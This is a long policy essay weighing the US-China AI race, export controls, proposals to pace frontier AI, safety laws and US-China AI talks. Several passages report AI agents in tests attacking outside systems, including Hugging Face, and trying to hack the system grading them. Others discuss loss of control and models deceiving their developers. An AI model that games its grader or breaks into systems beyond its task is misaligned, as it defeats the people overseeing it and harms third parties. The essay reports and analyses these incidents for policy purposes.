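DeepSeek's R1, which critics cite as proof that the controls failed, was an imperfect test of them. Amodei, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's chips included some H800s, which were legal to sell to China until the government tightened the rules in 2023, and about 10,000 H100s, which must have been smuggled or obtained through another country. He said the controls were meant to stop a company from getting a million chips, not tens of thousands, because a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars is much harder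 to hide.

The main objection to the export controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. The controls may have sped up Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, though they didn't start it. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He thinks that will be too late to matter, because he expects the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030.

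An example with invented numbers shows why the date matters. Suppose Chinese companies can import 100,000 chips a year and Chinese factories make the equivalent of 10,000. If imports continue, Chinese production grows by 30% a year. If America bans the sales, Chinese factories get all the customers and their production grows by 60% a year.

| Year | New chips if America sells | New chips if America doesn't |
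| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 113,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 122,000 | 41,000 |
| 5 | 137,000 | 105,000 |
| 6 | 148,000 | 168,000 |

The ban leaves China with fewer new chips for five years and more from the sixth year on. If the ban raised growth only to 40%, China wouldn't have more new chips until the ninth year. An official who expects AGI in three years should therefore support the ban even if it will eventually backfire. One who expects AGI in 15 years, or expects no single decisive moment, has more reason to allow sales.

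The case for selling is weaker than it looks in the table, because Beijing has refused the H200. If China is going to reserve much of its market for its own chipmakers, American sales won't do much to hold them back. On the evidence so far, the controls have slowed Chinese labs more than they have helped Chinese chipmakers, and that should remain true for at least the next few years.

The critic in The Cairo Review estimates that the export controls also do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage to chip companies and their suppliers, and points out that China has retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electric cars and many other products. The critic also warned that American policy would block any international progress on AI safety. That prediction looks too strong now that the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, though the controls may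 still make those talks harder.

### Building faster

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most direct call for a full-speed race. Its first recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which lets the government have its orders filled before those of other customers.

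Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the 793-page report that day and found no evidence in it for this claim. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with its own recommendation. Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commission referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. It also defined AGI both as AI at least as good as people and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

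The mistakes don't show that the recommendation was wrong, and a commission might know more than it can publish. But anyone proposing a project on this scale should offer some evidence that China is running one too. Helberg was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, and he later joined Trump's State Department.

Congress did not set up the programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but it aims to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research rather than to build AGI.

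In July 2025 the administration published its main AI plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Sacks helped write. *Winning the Race* argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is a race for market share and influence, and a country could win it without being first to AGI. Many of the plan's more than 90 proposals were about removing regulations and exporting American AI, but others called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, security testing of frontier models, and research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

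On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. The order covered projects that cost at least $500 million or needed more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines and plants to supply them. It shortened environmental reviews and opened federal land to construction. In his last week in office, Biden had also ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, so this part of the policy is fairly bipartisan.

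Competition with China justifies faster construction better than it justifies most of the other policies, because electricity is China's clearest advantage. Building faster also doesn't require less testing, and a lab with more compute can use more of it for safety work. But the Action Plan also rejected "radical climate dogma", and Trump had promised to cut environmental rules and produce more fossil fuel long before he talked much about AI. Data centres gave him another reason to do so. People who live near data centres worry about their electricity bills, and appeals to competition with China don't lower them.

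### Overriding state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters repeated the industry's argument that differing state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. The argument about China had not united even the president's party, as seventeen Republican governors had opposed the ban.

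In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order arguing that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that excessive state regulation was holding American companies back. The order set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the effect depends on the courts and on how much states want the money.

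Conflicting state rules do impose costs, but a single national standard would remove the conflict just as effectively as having no rules. The costs also vary by law. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. Complying may take a company's lawyers some weeks, but it would hardly erase a lead of several months. Other state laws, such as those on discrimination by AI in hiring, have little to do with who builds AGI first. Republicans who dislike regulation and companies that want lower costs had good reasons to support the override regardless of competition with China.

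Amodei's position shows that the argument doesn't have to lead there. He told ChinaTalk that people who say China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down are "absolutely correct", but he also publicly opposed the ten-year ban. He proposes using chip controls to build a lead large enough for America to adopt some regulation without falling behind.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has generally treated losing to China as a bigger danger than AI itself. In June 2026, Seth reported, Scott Bessent ranked China getting ahead as a bigger concern than safety or job losses. By September, models from several American companies had broken into outside systems during tests, and calls for a slowdown were growing. That month, Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax".

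His response to those incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
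2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this.

These are sensible measures, and the outside audits would be a real improvement for companies that have none. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no limit on how capable a model may become and creates no new legal requirement for a company to delay one that fails an audit. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

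In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Sacks presents it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Basu notes that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. That report, if right, is a good reason to doubt that self-policing is enough.

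The accord is easy to reconcile with a race because it barely slows anyone down. In early November Trump seemed to go a little further, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That is close to the more cautious view that America should keep a lead and use part of it for safety. He also conceded that some rules are compatible with staying ahead, which his officials had often denied. But two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He has not said how much delay he would accept, so it is hard to tell whether his policy has changed.

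### What Americans want

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between safety and speed, most choose safety. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a foundation that wants America to lead in technology. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI to develop as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question did not mention China, and people may answer differently when they are thinking about a rival.

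The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, measured support for the argument more directly in a 2024 poll. It asked American voters to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the pollsters described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it sound like a way of resisting China too. The result probably overstates how many people would accept a smaller lead for safety.

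On chips, Americans are closer to the hawks. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports a survey that the Ronald Reagan Institute published on 3 December 2026. In it, 64% thought semiconductor trade policy should prioritise stopping China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, while 24% favoured letting American companies sell their technology abroad. Support for strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips was lower, at 57% with 36% against, perhaps because that question did not mention the military.

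A person can consistently want both safety rules at home and fewer chips for China, as Amodei does. But none of these questions was about how many months of America's lead people would give up for safety, which is the choice policymakers would face.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. AI seems to have decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. Still, the campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and those that favoured stricter safety rules did well.

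The result will probably make little difference to chip controls, which both parties already support. It matters more for regulation. A Democratic Congress is less likely to override state laws without replacing them with strong national rules, and its committees can summon AI executives and demand documents about their safety testing. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of such a Congress's agenda. Any new law would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

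## Slowing down without losing the lead

Anyone who wants to slow American AI down has to address the argument's fifth premise, that no slower course would do as well as racing. The option that requires the least from Beijing is for the United States to slow down alone, using up some of its lead to make AI safer.

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier.

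Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 post, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to fit a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Even with pacing, AI would improve quickly by any ordinary standard.

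### A slowdown as long as the lead

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that its progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in OpenAI's tests. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

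He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. He compares studying alignment on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can learn a lot from them.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
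2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. Some of this needs the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but it doesn't think one company can do much by slowing down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, repeats the company's view that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

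A country has more room to slow down than a single company does, but Amodei sets a limit on that too. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more than that, Amodei expects projects linked to the Party to pull ahead. Those projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily.

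This limit fits badly with the rest of the plan. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but by most measurements the American lead is three to eight months. He hopes to lengthen it, and in the same essay he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

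The limit also depends on which lead he means. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists a dozen possibilities, from cyber offence to robotics. By the latest estimates, American companies could slow down by about three months if the lead that matters is in general ability, and by six or seven months if it is in hacking. They could slow down for longer if their best unreleased models are further ahead than outsiders know.

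### What exactly to slow down

Companies that agreed to slow down would have to decide what that meant. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sets out some options. Companies could limit how capable their models become, how much compute they use for research, or what share of their resources goes to developing new models rather than serving existing ones. Someone would then have to check that each company complied. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to do this, but Leicht's co-author, Scott Singer, warns that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

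In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law based on five principles:

- companies assess the risks of their models
- they submit to testing and auditing
- they admit embedded evaluators
- speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement
- the industry paces the frontier more generally.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei wants these to be a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

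The speed limit matters most for the race, because recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think a short lead could be decisive. A country that adopts the limit gives up that possible advantage. This is fairly safe while its rival is still some way from automating its own research, but becomes riskier as the rival gets closer. A speed limit that only America observed would therefore be temporary, unless Chinese labs had too little compute to make full use of automated research.

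On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would agree on a series of limits, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

To measure how capable a model is, they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text:

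$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here N is the number of words in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

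Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that labs can calculate with little compute. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on the idea together, but he had serious objections. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

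That last objection is the most worrying. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a lab near the limit could keep making its models more capable that way. But a model that learns from rewards can also learn to get them by cheating, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hack their grader. A poor measure could therefore lead labs to use a riskier kind of training while their scores barely changed.

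### Whether extra compute can pay for it

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, makes the most detailed case that America can slow down without putting its national security at too much risk. Avi Parrack assumes that pacing would improve safety and asks how much it would weaken national security. Under pacing, labs would limit the compute they use for research but keep deploying their existing models. Parrack thinks America's security could withstand this because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than models that are a few months ahead.

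A lab with more compute can do research faster because it can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. The speedup is less than proportional, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

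Those two figures fit a rule in which speed rises with the square root of compute, as the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. If that rule holds, an American lab could choose among these options:

| Research compute, compared with the Chinese lab | Research speed, compared with the Chinese lab | Share of the American lab's compute left over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 times | 1.9 times | None |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 43% |
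| The same | The same | 71% |

In the middle row, the American lab spends more than two-fifths of its compute on safety and security and still pulls ahead. In the last row, it keeps its lead but doesn't extend it. On these figures, a country could slow down considerably for years without using up its lead, a much more hopeful conclusion than Amodei's.

However, if American research were already almost twice as fast, the gap should have grown by most of a year over the past year. It seems to have hardly changed, although the measurements are only roughly comparable. Parrack's estimate may describe a near future in which AI does more of the research, because compute replaces human effort only as far as AI can do the work. Or Chinese labs may be making up for slower research by copying.

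Parrack also estimates that if American and Chinese models were equally good, America could still run about nine times as many AI workers, including several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China used half its compute for research and one American lab matched that, America would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, taking China's total as 1). If four American labs each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 14.

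Having more AIs helps less in some contests than in others, and nine mediocre AI defenders might not find the flaw that one better attacker exploits. But the calculation suggests that losing the lead in model quality would not immediately leave America helpless.

### How the compute case could fail

Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong. The first is that China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. On Parrack's figures this wouldn't end the American lead, since a single American lab would need only a ninth of the country's compute to match all of China's. If five companies shared American compute equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as the whole of China. But the companies use a lot of their compute to serve customers, so in an emergency they might have to turn some away.

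The second, and the most serious of the three, is that export controls might fail while America was going slower. If the national ratio fell from 9:1 to 2:1, a leading American lab's advantage over its Chinese counterpart would fall from 3.5 to about 0.8, and the Chinese lab would do research faster. Any slowdown would then use up the lead quickly. China would need time to buy and install the chips, though, so American labs would probably have some warning.

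The third is that America might lose its lead by misjudging how close China was. Having more AI workers would reduce the harm. American labs could also quickly resume using their idle research compute if they had kept building data centres, so limiting research compute is much easier to reverse than halting construction.

Parrack adds that going slower might lose less time than it seems, because accidents also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved towards them. Avoiding such accidents would make up for some of the time lost by slowing down, but probably only a small part if labs went at half speed for a year.

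A slower pace would also give American labs more time to protect their models and secrets from Chinese spies. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal most of it overnight. If that is right, a few months spent on security could help America more than the same months spent on research.

### Whether China would slow down too

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese labs would keep the same pace if American ones slowed down. *America First*, a Substack post, questions this. If Chinese companies build on what American models can do, they will have less to build on when American models improve more slowly. America might then slow AI progress worldwide by itself and keep its lead.

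A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose America is six months ahead and drops to half speed. If Chinese labs don't depend on American models at all, they catch up in 12 months, and by then America is six months behind where it would otherwise have been. But if half of China's progress comes from American models, China drops to three-quarters of its old speed. It then takes 24 months to catch up, and America gains a year for safety instead of six months. In general

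$$D = \frac{L}{1 - f}$$

where L is the lead in months, f is the share of Chinese progress that depends on American models, and D is the delay America can afford before China draws level. Amodei's limit is the special case in which f is zero.

| American lead | Affordable delay if f = 0 | If f = one half | If f = three-quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
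| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

If f is high enough, even a short lead could provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Nobody has measured f, and the post's writer admits the idea is speculation. Moonshot's denial that it copied American models suggests a low value, while American complaints about distillation suggest a higher one. f would also probably fall as Chinese labs did more of their own research, so America shouldn't rely on a high value for long.

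The same post suggests that American labs could slow the release of new abilities without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. That would protect their lead but do little to reduce the danger of losing control of a model inside a lab, as happened in the summer's incidents.

### What ordinary safety rules would cost

Most safety laws do far less than pacing would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander worked out the cost of laws in California and New York and of a federal proposal. They mostly required the biggest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report bad results.

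He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, spent about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. The next big OpenAI model would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1% to that. People who worked at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for the rules that campaigners wanted next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

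He started from an American advantage in compute of ten to one. If rules make training 2% more expensive, the advantage becomes

$$\frac{10}{1.02} \approx 9.8$$

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the rules would delay America by three to six days. To delay it by a month, they would have to make training about 10% to 21% more expensive.

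He thinks chip sales matter far more. In one scenario he cites, selling China advanced chips would shrink America's advantage in new compute from 10 to 30 times down to about twice. He also argues that safety rules might help America in the race, because stricter security would keep Chinese spies out and preventing a disaster now might prevent a panicked overreaction later. But he worries about other kinds of regulation, such as a Colorado law that makes schools and small businesses assess whether the AI they use discriminates. Such a law could slow AI adoption, which is where he thinks China hopes to win.

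Alexander's estimate is a strong answer to companies that call ordinary testing a gift to China. It doesn't show that pacing would cause little delay, because it treats the rules mainly as an extra expense. A mandatory two-month wait delays a lab by two months, however little money it costs. And if labs ran their research at half speed for a year, they would lose about six months, at least 30 times the delay he estimates for the rules.

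### How much safety the time would buy

The value of a delay depends on how much safer it makes AI, and researchers have only rough guesses. In an early 2026 reply to an essay by Amodei, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%. If Anthropic were leading by three months and used the time to be careful, he thought the chance would still be perhaps 20%. He expected the risk to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, though he gave no figure and thought such a lead unlikely.

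The 20% figure also assumes that a fairly careful company is in front, so three months doesn't account for the whole difference between 40% and 20%. His reason for thinking that three months is too short matters more. He argues that once AI automates AI research, labs may quickly reach systems far more capable than people. Today's methods wouldn't keep such systems under control, and people might not understand what the systems were doing even after a long investigation. The main hope is to use AI that is still manageable to do years' worth of safety research before that point. Three months leaves little time to do this research or to check that the AI did it honestly.

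Greenblatt thinks that a country with more compute than its rival could gain time by using only as much on capabilities as the rival does and putting the rest into safety, much as Parrack proposes. But he expects progress to be much faster by default at the stage when slowing down would help most, so even cutting research compute to a fifth or a tenth might gain only a modest amount of calendar time. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a cut to a tenth makes research about three times slower. If progress had already become ten times faster, it would still be about three times its old speed after the cut.

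Kevin Gan's example gives another rough guide. In it, slowing three competing labs from 18 months to 69 cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If every extra month reduced the chance by the same proportion, which is only a convenient assumption, each extra year would halve it. Six extra months would bring 75% down to 53%, and two extra years to about 19%.

These guesses rest on different assumptions, but both suggest that a few months would help without making AI anywhere near safe. This is consistent with Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* that "every month of lead will matter for safety", but it gives little support to the idea that a lead of a few months is enough.

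When labs use the time also matters. A month near the dangerous stage is probably worth more than a month now, because researchers could study more relevant models and would have better AI to help them. That favours saving the lead for later, but a lab may not recognise the dangerous stage until it has passed, and by then a rival may have erased the lead by theft. Some work, such as improving security, is also more useful early. A sensible plan would probably use a little of the lead now and keep most of it for the stage when AI starts to do nearly all the research.

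### The complaint that slowing down helps China

Many opponents think even a short delay is too much. President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) quotes both.

If America's lead is only three months, losing a month would cut it by a third, so Zuckerberg's warning isn't absurd. But the loss would matter greatly only if a two-month lead were worth far less than a three-month one. That could be true if recursive self-improvement were about to begin. It is much harder to believe if the contest will last for years. Meta also had an obvious interest in avoiding rules on releases.

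The Patriot Post raises a better objection, that America would have to hold back before it could know whether China would do the same. Meanwhile, China could go on smuggling chips, renting them abroad and stealing models. This would be a strong reason not to halt for good, but Amodei's plan doesn't depend on China holding back. American labs could watch Chinese models improve and speed up again if the gap closed. But Chinese labs might hide their best models, and the Americans would then find out late that the gap had closed. Keeping a few months of the lead in reserve would help with that, though it would make the slowdown even shorter.

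In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". Leavy sees two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or providing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and thinks Anthropic's plan threatens both. No owner can withdraw an open-weight model when something goes wrong, so rules that require this would in effect ban such models. China already leads in open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months.

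The point about open-weight models is a good one, and rules written for the most capable closed models could easily harm weaker open ones unnecessarily. But the two ways to win conflict, since giving away America's best model would shrink its lead in the race to superintelligence more than any pacing plan would.

Other critics object to the companies organising this themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and argues that the industry shouldn't police itself. A shared speed limit does tend to protect whoever is in front. That is a good reason for the government to set the limit, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea. But Trump had shown no interest in setting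 one. Leicht also warns that nearly all the danger would remain if even one major developer refused to join.

### The complaint that the limit is too tight

Critics on the other side think the plan would barely slow the race. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. But he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, leads other companies to race as well. He had been equally unimpressed in January, when Amodei hoped for a "slight moderation" in the pace, which Mowshowitz compared with a path he thought likely to kill everyone.

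The limit also doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. If Chinese labs caught up, the rule would allow American labs no delay, even if they had just discovered that their newest model was deceiving them. It would allow the longest delays when America was comfortably ahead and none in a close race, when both sides would be most tempted to cut corners.

Amodei would answer that a longer delay wouldn't remove the danger, because a less careful Chinese lab would then build the same thing. That reply is fair if Chinese labs would carry on anyway and take less care. Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. The public record does show less testing there, but also some improvement. Shultz also disputes Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks. That claim is hard to defend after a summer in which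 their models broke into other organisations' systems.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of a deeper contradiction, warning that AI may escape human control but assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Party. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei lists loss of control in China as the first danger and Chinese military power as the second. But the criticism exposes a weakness in the limit. If a Chinese lab would probably lose control of its AI, taking the lead would be terrible for China too, and Beijing would have its own reason to slow down. Singer thinks Beijing probably rejected pacing because of its rivalry with Washington, and may change its mind as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

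The evidence suggests that America could slow down by some months without China's help and still keep its lead, and perhaps by more if its extra compute matters as much as Parrack believes. It probably couldn't slow down by the two or three years that Greenblatt thinks would make a substantial difference. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In December he said he would support one, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

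## Agreement with China, and deterrence

If the United States can slow down alone for only a matter of months, the fifth premise depends on whether anything besides winning could prevent a dangerous Chinese lead. An agreement might prevent one if both countries kept to the same limits. Deterrence might work even without trust, if each country expected the other to wreck any attempt to dominate the world with AI.

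### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The most important was an agreement that November between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like its earlier climate talks with Washington. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

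Official talks then stopped for two years. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart them, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that the United States had not yet issued a similar statement.

Xi visited Washington in September, and this time both governments announced the results. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for AI. But the Chinese list of outcomes, *China and the United States Reach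 Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), still calls it the "AI Dialogue" and says its purpose is to "exchange views". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The incident channel could be useful if, for example, a swarm of American AI agents escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese bank. A prompt warning might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of the US government. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents were serious enough to report. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

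Neither leader wanted to go much further. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both had rebuffed calls to slow AI down. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged them to discuss doing so, but the Chinese list of outcomes doesn't mention it. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down joint safety work and announced his voluntary accord with American companies. But he kept the dialogue, and in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent still expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

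Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. He called this one of the trip's main achievements. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement.

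Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned the round of AI talks due that month.

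| Date | What the leaders agreed | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | People, not AI, control nuclear weapons | How anyone would check |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI | Whether it will ever discuss limits |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count and what follows an alert |
| November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions (American account) | What taking part means, and whether Beijing describes the deal the same way |

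None of this is legally binding, and there are no inspections, penalties, or limits on how capable a model may become. An officer who approves an AI's target list in ten seconds would arguably satisfy the Shenzhen understanding. But the analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw some value in the September summit, because the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

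Experts disagree about how much further Beijing would go. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues from a Chinese perspective for practical cooperation alongside competition. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written by a former American arms control official for the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue but doubts that it would make robust safety commitments or keep them. Sarah Kreps, in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks the problem lies on both sides, because each wants to avoid a catastrophe but also values AI as a means of competing.

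### What a deal would have to check

If the two governments agreed to limit the compute used to train any one model, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where the chips were and what they were being used for.

Counting chips is the easiest part of verifying an agreement, because few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre by its serial number. They would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as foreign ones, and would have to account for chips already smuggled.

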